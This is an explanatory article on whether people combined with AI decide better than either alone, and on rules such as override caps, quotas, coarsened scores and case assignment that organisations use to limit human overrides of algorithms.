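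The tasks were also unlike most decisions that organisations care about. Crowdworkers, who do small tasks online for pay, supplied 44% of the results. Someone judging whether a hotel review is fake reads the same text as the AI and has no customers to call, so they have little private information to add. The suppliers who overrode a credit model and the merchants who knew their car parts were much better placed to add information the AI lacked.

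The benchmark is also somewhat unfair to combinations, because the researchers pick the better performer after seeing the scores. Suppose people and an AI would each get 75% right in the long run, but in one experiment people happen to score 72% and the AI 78%. A combination that scores 76% then counts as a loss against the 78% benchmark, even though it beats the 75% that either would normally achieve. This bias matters most when the two are closely matched. It probably explains little of the −0.53, because in those experiments the AI outperformed people by more than a standard deviation on average.

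Publication bias doesn't seem to explain the loss either. Journals presumably prefer to publish successful partnerships, and the researchers found no sign of missing studies when they compared the combinations with the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. They did find signs of missing studies in the comparison with people alone, so the gain of 0.64 may be too high.

Finally, only three experiments assigned different parts of a task to the person and the AI. Their average effect of +0.22 is too uncertain to mean much, but in two of them the combination was more accurate than either the person or the AI alone. In one, physical therapists gave an AI feedback on particular features of a patient's movement, and the AI then made the assessment. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 87% without their input and 75% for the therapists alone. In another, an AI classified the images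 on which its confidence was expected to exceed a person's and left the rest to people. Accuracy was 84%, compared with 75% for the AI alone and 67% for people alone. In the third, people edited summaries that an AI had drafted, and the results were slightly worse than summaries people wrote from scratch.

### What the reviewers objected to

According to the reviewers' reports, which Nature Human Behaviour published as *Peer Review Information*, the first version of the paper covered only 25 studies and included new experiments on writing web pages with GPT-3. The published version omits those experiments and covers three times as many papers.

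One reviewer doubted that average performance was the right measure. The reviewer argued that hospitals and courts keep people involved because they fear rare, terrible errors, and that "human supervision can protect against tail errors" even when it lowers the average. For example, a person who reviews 1,000 AI decisions might spoil 20 good ones and correct 5 bad ones, which lowers accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. But if each of the 5 corrected errors would have done ten times as much harm as each of the 20 new ones, the overrides prevented 2.5 times as much harm as they caused.

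The reply to the reviewer recommended measures that weight errors by how much harm they cause, and said that comparing the combination with people alone is appropriate when stakes are high. That comparison doesn't really answer the objection, because it can also average over minor and serious errors. But the reviewer offered no evidence that people catch the terrible errors, and the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment often failed to notice when the AI was badly wrong.

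Another reviewer objected to "weak synergy", the paper's original term for a human-AI combination doing better than a person alone, because Google and PowerPoint would meet that standard. The paper now uses "augmentation". A third reviewer complained that combining results where people were stronger with results where the AI was stronger "masks important information", and asked for separate figures. These were added to the supplement and turned out to be more useful than the headline result.

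### Generative AI

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the meta-analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. AI agents find and read the papers and extract the numbers, and the analysis updates automatically as new papers appear. By October 2026 it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier meta-analysis.

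People with generative AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. Excluding eight unusual experiments reduces that loss to 0.20.

The evidence for the loss comes from only the 54 of 451 experiments that also tested the AI alone, and those 54 may not be typical. Automating the review also adds some risk of error. The researchers checked samples of just 30 papers at each stage and had a different company's model do the same. That model found no wrong numbers among the extracted results, but it agreed with only 83% of the decisions about which papers to include after a full reading. Most of the disagreements arose because it couldn't open some of the papers.

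Dividing the work between a person and an AI was associated with better results, relative both to people alone and to whichever of the person or AI did better alone. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, unlike in the 2024 analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests, and present these associations as ideas for future experiments.

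The update doesn't show how the loss changes as models get stronger. It includes only peer-reviewed papers, and peer review is slow, so most of the experiments must have used models well behind those of late 2026. If the earlier split still holds, discretion should do more harm as models improve, because overrides did harm on tasks where the model was better than people, and there will be more of those tasks.

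### Doctors with language models

The few medical trials with an AI-only arm mostly fit this pattern. In a 2024 randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through written cases using their usual reference sources, either with or without a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who didn't have it.

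Bad overrides are only one possible reason for that gap. The doctors were given access to a chatbot rather than a recommendation, so they had to decide whether to ask it anything and what to ask. Some may have asked poor questions, and others may never have seen the answer that would have helped.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten peer-reviewed studies available by June 2025 and pooled their results. Two studies measured diagnostic accuracy. Together they suggest that doctors using a model were 1.59 times as likely to be right as doctors without one, but the plausible range, from 0.08 to 33 times, is too wide to show whether the model helped. Two others used broader scores for diagnosis and treatment and showed a gain of about 5 percentage points. In studies that also tested the model alone, doctors using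 it didn't consistently outperform it.

*Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine* reported a similar result. Physicians scored 29.0 on average alone and 33.6 with an AI, while the AI alone scored 33.8. Any changes the physicians made had no detectable effect on the average, but the study used only five cases.

In the pilot trial *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, by contrast, clinicians working with a model wrote the highest-rated discharge summaries and referrals, which averaged 7.8 and 8.0 out of 10. The model alone did worst on most measures of quality. This pattern would be expected from the 2024 meta-analysis for a creation task in which the AI is weaker than the human.

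More realistic trials tend to leave out the AI-only arm. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* compared clinicians with and without a language model during real appointments. Those with the model had 1.74 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis, which is good evidence of augmentation. For the most serious alerts, an expert panel also judged whether clinicians had been right to follow or ignore the advice. Other trials could use this method to evaluate overrides without letting a machine treat patients by itself.

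### Pooling answers instead of giving someone the final say

In everything covered so far, a person sees the AI's answer and then decides. An organisation could instead collect both answers separately and combine them by a fixed rule. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, using 2,133 written medical cases. Physicians had submitted 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses on an online training platform, and the researchers asked five language models for lists for the same cases.

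A diagnosis gets 1 point for first place on a list, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. The researchers multiply each list's points by a weight that reflects how accurate the physician or model behind it was on a separate set of cases, then add up the points for each diagnosis. Suppose a physician with a weight of 1 lists a lung clot first and pneumonia second. A model with a weight of 1.2 lists pneumonia first, heart failure second and a lung clot third. The lung clot gets 1 + 1.2/3 = 1.4 points, pneumonia gets 1/2 + 1.2 = 1.7 and heart failure gets 1.2/2 = 0.6, so pneumonia ranks first on the combined list.

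The five models together did better than 85% of the physicians. Even so, adding a single physician's list to any one model improved its results. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, an individual physician included it 30% to 38% of the time, often in first place. The models tended to make the same mistakes as each other, while physicians made different ones.

The physicians and the models read the same case descriptions, so nobody had private information in the usual sense. But the physicians had different knowledge and blind spots, and the scoring rule could use these differences without anyone having to judge when the AI was wrong. This works best for open-ended questions, as the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* points out. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, but two wrong diagnoses seldom do, because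 there are tens of thousands of possible disorders. Agreement on a diagnosis is therefore a strong sign that both are right.

Zöller and colleagues simulated these groups from stored answers to teaching cases, which may have made the gains look larger than they would be in a clinic. Adding a physician helped the best model least, so the gain may well be smaller with current models than with the older ones tested, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The study also had no group of physicians who saw a model's answer before deciding, so it can't show whether pooling beats discretion.

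Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, made that comparison using ten sets of past yes-or-no judgments, on subjects from skin cancer to deepfakes. Under their rule, a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer is the decision, and if not, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. In all ten sets, the rule was more accurate than people advised by the AI, by 4.5 percentage points overall.

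The averages they report show where the difference comes from. The person and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases, and the table shows how those disagreements turned out, per 1,000 cases.

| | Cases | Right when the person saw the AI's answer | Right when a second person broke the tie | Right if the AI decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 210 | 71 | 149 | 210 |
| AI was wrong | 130 | 104 | 61 | 0 |
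| Total | 340 | 175 | 210 | 210 |

People who saw the AI disagree with them kept their own answer in 243 of these 340 cases. The AI was wrong in 104 of the 243, or 43%, which is below the 50% needed to break even, so these overrides lowered accuracy by about 3.5 points compared with following the AI. These figures are rounded averages over very different tasks, but the pooled evidence hardly allows a more direct application of the break-even rule.

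The tiebreakers did better than the advised people, but on these figures they only matched the AI. Berger and colleagues report that the rule narrowed the gap on tasks where advised people had done worse than the AI, and increased their lead on tasks where they had done better.

The tiebreak rule needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and that person has to be reasonably good at the task. In one of the ten sets, people judging hotel reviews were right 51% of the time on their own, while the AI was right 87% of the time. When the AI also explained its answers, people who had its advice did better than the tiebreak rule in three of the seven versions of that experiment, because a tiebreaker who is nearly guessing rejects about half of the AI's correct answers in the cases they decide.

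## Rules that limit or redirect human overrides

Pooling answers by a fixed rule takes the final decision away from the person. An organisation can instead keep a person in charge without giving them full discretion. Costello and colleagues' slider made overriding easier, but an organisation can also limit the number of overrides, change what people see before they decide, or choose which cases reach them.

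### Two overrides per machine

*A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested a limit on overrides at a Chinese retailer with more than 59,000 smart vending machines and 4,000 products. An algorithm recommends how much stock each machine should get. The researchers randomly assigned each of 553 workers to one of three rules. Some couldn't override the algorithm, some could override it freely, and the rest could cut the recommended stock of at most two products per machine.

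Unrestricted overrides reduced inventory by 1.95% but also cut sales by 1.19%. Capped overrides reduced inventory by 1.28%, about two-thirds as much, without harming sales. Because one group had no overrides, the experiment directly measures how the algorithm performs alone, which most studies of judges, doctors and lenders can't do.

Free overrides do harm overall if they lose more margin on sales than they save in the cost of holding stock. Suppose a machine holds 1,000 yuan of stock and sells 3,000 yuan's worth a month at a 30% margin. Free overrides would reduce the stock by 19.50 yuan and lose about 10.70 yuan of margin every month. They would lose money overall unless holding stock costs more than half its value each month, which might be true of fresh sandwiches but not of canned drinks.

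A cap can help even if workers learn nothing from it. In the invented example below, a worker considers cutting the stock of five products. She overestimates the benefit of each cut by 10 yuan, perhaps because less stock means less to carry.

| Product | True effect of the cut (yuan) | Worker's estimate (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Iced tea | +8 | +18 |
| Crisps | +4 | +14 |
| Chocolate | −2 | +8 |
| Juice | −5 | +5 |
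| Water | −8 | +2 |

If she can override freely, she makes all five cuts, and the company loses 3 yuan. With a cap of two, she cuts only iced tea and crisps, and the company gains 12 yuan. Her estimates are just as biased under the cap, but she ranks the products correctly, and her ranking alone determines which two she cuts.

The cap works less well if the bias also distorts the ranking. If she dislikes carrying water so much that she overestimates by 25 yuan the benefit of cutting it, her estimate for water is +17 yuan. She then cuts iced tea and water, and the company gains nothing. A cap also does harm when most of a worker's overrides are good, because it blocks some of them.

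Zhao and colleagues found that workers with the cap chose better products to override. Their evidence includes estimates of *local average treatment effects*, which are the effects of overriding on the products that workers changed because the rules let them. Hoffman and colleagues couldn't tell from their hiring data whether managers make their best exceptions first, but the workers in Zhao and colleagues' study seem to have known which of their overrides were best, at least when the cap made them choose.

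The gains were largest for experienced workers, products with high incentives and products in their growth stage. Car-parts merchants also did best with growing products. A personalised version of the policy raised the probability of a sale by a further 9.1%, but in a simulation rather than in the experiment.

### Saving overrides for later

A worker at a vending machine can consider every product before choosing two, but a caseworker with five overrides a month has to decide whether to use one on today's family without knowing who will arrive next week.

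Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, work out how she should spend them. In their model, two households compete for one place in transitional housing in each period. The default rule gives it to the household in greater need, and an override gives it to the other household when that one would benefit more. Let $V(\tau, k)$ be the total welfare the caseworker can expect with $\tau$ periods and $k$ overrides left. She should override when the gain is at least

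$$V(\tau-1, k) - V(\tau-1, k-1),$$

which is how much the override would be worth if she saved it.

Suppose she has one override to use within two weeks. Each week there is a 50% chance that the default is already the best choice, a 25% chance that an override would bring a gain of 2, and a 25% chance that it would bring a gain of 10. An override saved for the second week is worth 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 3 on average, so in the first week she should use it for a gain of 10 but not for a gain of 2. If she had three weeks, saving it in the first week would be worth 4.75 on average, because she would have two more chances of a large gain.

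If the possible gains were 5 and 7 instead, an override saved for the second week would still be worth 3, but she should now use it in the first week for either gain. Waiting is unlikely to bring an exceptionally large one. Multiplying every gain by 100 would change none of these choices, since the value of waiting would also be multiplied by 100. Pokharel and colleagues prove for a broad class of distributions that how often an ideal caseworker overrides depends on the shape of the distribution of gains, not on their size.

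In one simulation, an ideal caseworker had five overrides to use over 20 periods. She saved most of them for the end when rare cases brought very large gains, but used them at a nearly constant rate when the gains were more alike.

The researchers compared the model with records of homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there had no algorithm and no quota of overrides. The researchers trained a small decision tree to predict each placement from 34 facts about the household, then counted a placement as an override if it differed from the prediction. These "overrides" are therefore departures from the caseworkers' own habits, not from a recommendation they received.

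Caseworkers departed from the predictions more readily when there was room. When about four more households than usual had left transitional housing in the previous week, caseworkers had 19% lower odds of sending someone to an emergency shelter despite a prediction of transitional housing. This fits the model, in which free places make an override easier, but Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that it would also fit almost any theory in which people respond to scarcity.

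The odds of a departure were also 24% higher on Mondays than on other weekdays, and 41% lower in December than in October, when the federal budget year starts. The model predicts early spending when households' possible gains are fairly equal. But families who wait over the weekend may have more unusual needs by Monday, which would raise Monday departures without any rationing. Early spending is uncommon even in the model. In its two-period examples, the caseworker spent more often in the first period only when households' possible improvements were almost identical.

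The records also don't show how much any override helped, so the case for a quota over time rests on the theory. When cases are fairly alike, the theory gives a reason to prefer a cap that renews with every machine or shift. Where a rare override could prevent a disaster, a quota that people can save up makes more sense, though someone who has used it up can't override the algorithm in the next emergency.

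### Showing the algorithm's reasons

A cap doesn't help people find the right cases to override. Tian Lu, Hongchang Wang and Yingjie Zhang studied what does help in *The Power of Disagreement* (2025), a field experiment on loan applications. Evaluators first made their own decision, then saw the algorithm's recommendation and made a final decision. The experiment varied whether evaluators had limited or rich information and whether they saw the algorithm's rationale.

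*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, an ASU News interview with Lu, introduces the study by saying that loan officers did better when "encouraged to critically evaluate" the advice. This is a little misleading, because the treatments changed what the evaluators saw and didn't prompt them to be critical.

The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* reports that the final decisions were better than both the evaluators' own decisions and the algorithm's in all four conditions. The 2024 meta-analysis didn't find this synergy on average for decisions. Lu reports on his research page, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, that showing the rationale increased the gain when evaluators had rich information and reduced it when they had limited information. This is plausibly because evaluators could check the algorithm's reasons only when they had enough facts.

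The algorithm was already very accurate, and Lu told ASU News that the gains came from a fairly small number of corrections. Disagreeing with it too often made decisions worse. Evaluators more often disagreed at the right time when the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict each other, for example if it counted an applicant's steady income in his favor but his employment record against him. Seeing the reasons made evaluators more selective about overriding the algorithm, without substantially increasing how often they did so.

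The study's fairness result is that evaluators working with the algorithm wrongly rejected fewer qualified applicants, without a significant rise in approvals of people who later defaulted. That is fairer to the applicants who would otherwise have been rejected, but it doesn't show whether gaps between groups, such as men and women, got smaller.

Lu's page also summarizes two micro-lending experiments that changed how evaluators approached the advice. In one, guiding evaluators to take the borrower's perspective and consider the borrower's circumstances improved accuracy. In the other, a nudge that presented evaluators as the main authority led them to process information more deeply and feel more responsible, but Lu reports only that their decisions got no worse.

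A simpler aid is to tell people which facts the algorithm uses. In experiments, Balakrishnan and colleagues found that people tend to settle on a number between their own estimate and the algorithm's, and that they did this less when given this information. A merchant who knows that the forecast includes last month's sales but ignores local roadworks can adjust it for the roadworks, and can leave it alone when she has noticed only the sales.

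### Hiding part of the score

Giving people less information can also improve decisions. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, asked 150 loan specialists to approve or deny simplified versions of real applications. Some saw no AI score and some saw the exact score. Three other groups learned only whether the score was above a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%. Each correct decision earned a bonus of ten cents.

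Specialists who saw only whether the score was above 50% were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the exact score, and 6 points more accurate than those without AI. They also decided about 7% faster than the group with exact scores. The 50% threshold also outperformed the other two thresholds, so the benefit came from the choice of threshold and not just from simplifying the score.

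To see why this can work, suppose an applicant should get a loan if the chance of repayment is above 50%. The AI's estimate is 60%, and the specialist's is 35%. If she knows nothing that the AI doesn't, she should approve the loan. But if she averages the two estimates, she gets 47.5% and denies it. Now suppose she learns only that the AI's estimate is above 50%. If estimates above 50% average 75%, she averages that with her 35%, gets 55% and approves.

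The coarse signal groups weak recommendations to approve, which a specialist would wrongly reject, with strong ones, which she would accept. Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that, for people who combine evidence imperfectly, some two-way split of the score would always beat the exact score if the designer knew each specialist's own impression of the case. Designers normally don't know this, so the best single threshold is roughly the score at which someone relying on the AI alone would switch from denying to approving.

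In this experiment, though, the specialists' impressions added no predictive information beyond the AI's score, so they would have done best by always following the AI. The 4-point gain from coarsening the scores closed 40% of the gap between the group with exact scores and that ideal. Overrides did less harm as a result, but they still left the specialists about 6 points worse than the AI alone would have been.

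A specialist with real private information could do worse under the same change. If her 35% reflects a phone call in which the applicant admitted he was about to lose his job, she may be right to approve at a score of 95% and deny at 60%, but she can't tell these cases apart with the coarse signal.

The benefits also varied between people. Men gained nearly four times as much from AI assistance as women, although both did equally well without it, and less experienced people gained more than experienced ones. The vending-machine cap, however, helped experienced workers most, which makes sense because a cap depends on what the worker knows, while advice is most useful to people who know less. Dreyfuss and Hoong predict that choosing a threshold for each specialist would add another 2.5 points, but this would require records of each specialist's past decisions.

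Dreyfuss and Hoong report that coarsening was no better than showing the full prediction in Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky's *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), where online participants checked facts. The two teams tested different people on different tasks, so it isn't clear which result would hold in a bank.

Redesigning a score can do little if people barely respond to it, as was the case for the admissions officers Lee and colleagues studied. Their experiment tested one kind of uncertainty, the arbitrary choice between two models that the researchers built the same way from slightly different historical data. Officers saw only one model's score and no sign that the other disagreed. The university used the scores mainly to help officers decide which files deserved an early or closer look, and no score admitted or excluded anyone by itself. Moving the boundaries between scores would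 probably have changed few admissions.

### Assigning whole cases

An organisation can also let the algorithm decide some cases alone and give people full discretion over the rest. In the fact-checking experiment, the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the others, along with the AI's full prediction. Participants made less effort when they saw a confident prediction, so their review of those cases added little. Showing people the prediction had negligible benefit even on the cases left to them.

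The best rule in the chest X-ray experiment instead mostly withheld the AI's prediction from radiologists, probably because they misused it differently from the fact-checkers. The radiologists' error was double counting, which is more harmful than giving the AI too little weight, as the fact-checkers did because they were overconfident in their own judgment.

Firms can also redirect discretion by changing who sees the recommendation. Lu's page describes a field experiment on purchasing at a Chinese environmental technology firm. When only managers saw the AI's recommendations, buyers worked harder, apparently because they felt competition and scrutiny. When buyers saw the recommendations, they made less effort and costs rose.

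### What each rule requires

The rules differ most in what an organisation has to know before it can use them.

| Rule | What the organisation must know first | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on each batch of cases | Roughly how many overrides are useful, and that people can rank them | Blocks good overrides, or people spend the allowance on favourites |
| Quota to spend over time | How often valuable cases arrive and how unequal the gains are | People run out too early or save overrides they never use |
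| Prompts and explanations | Which cues reveal the algorithm's mistakes, and whether people can check them | People ignore the cues or override too often |
| Coarser signals | The right threshold, and how much private information people have | Hides differences that a well-informed person needs |
| Assigning whole cases | How accurate the algorithm and people are on each kind of case | Nobody catches the algorithm's confident mistakes |

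A cap on overrides requires the least information. The vending company didn't have to estimate anyone's bias or predict which products workers would judge well, because the workers chose where to use their overrides. Assigning each case to either a person or the algorithm requires the most information, including outcomes for cases that the organisation may never have let the algorithm decide. Selective labels can make those outcomes hard to get. Assigning cases this way may also be unlawful where a person has to make the final decision, whereas caps, prompts and coarser signals can leave a person responsible for every case.

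All of these rules can become outdated when the algorithm improves, because fewer overrides are then useful. A cap of two overrides may suit an algorithm that gets six of a machine's 40 products wrong, but it is too loose for a new version that gets only one wrong.
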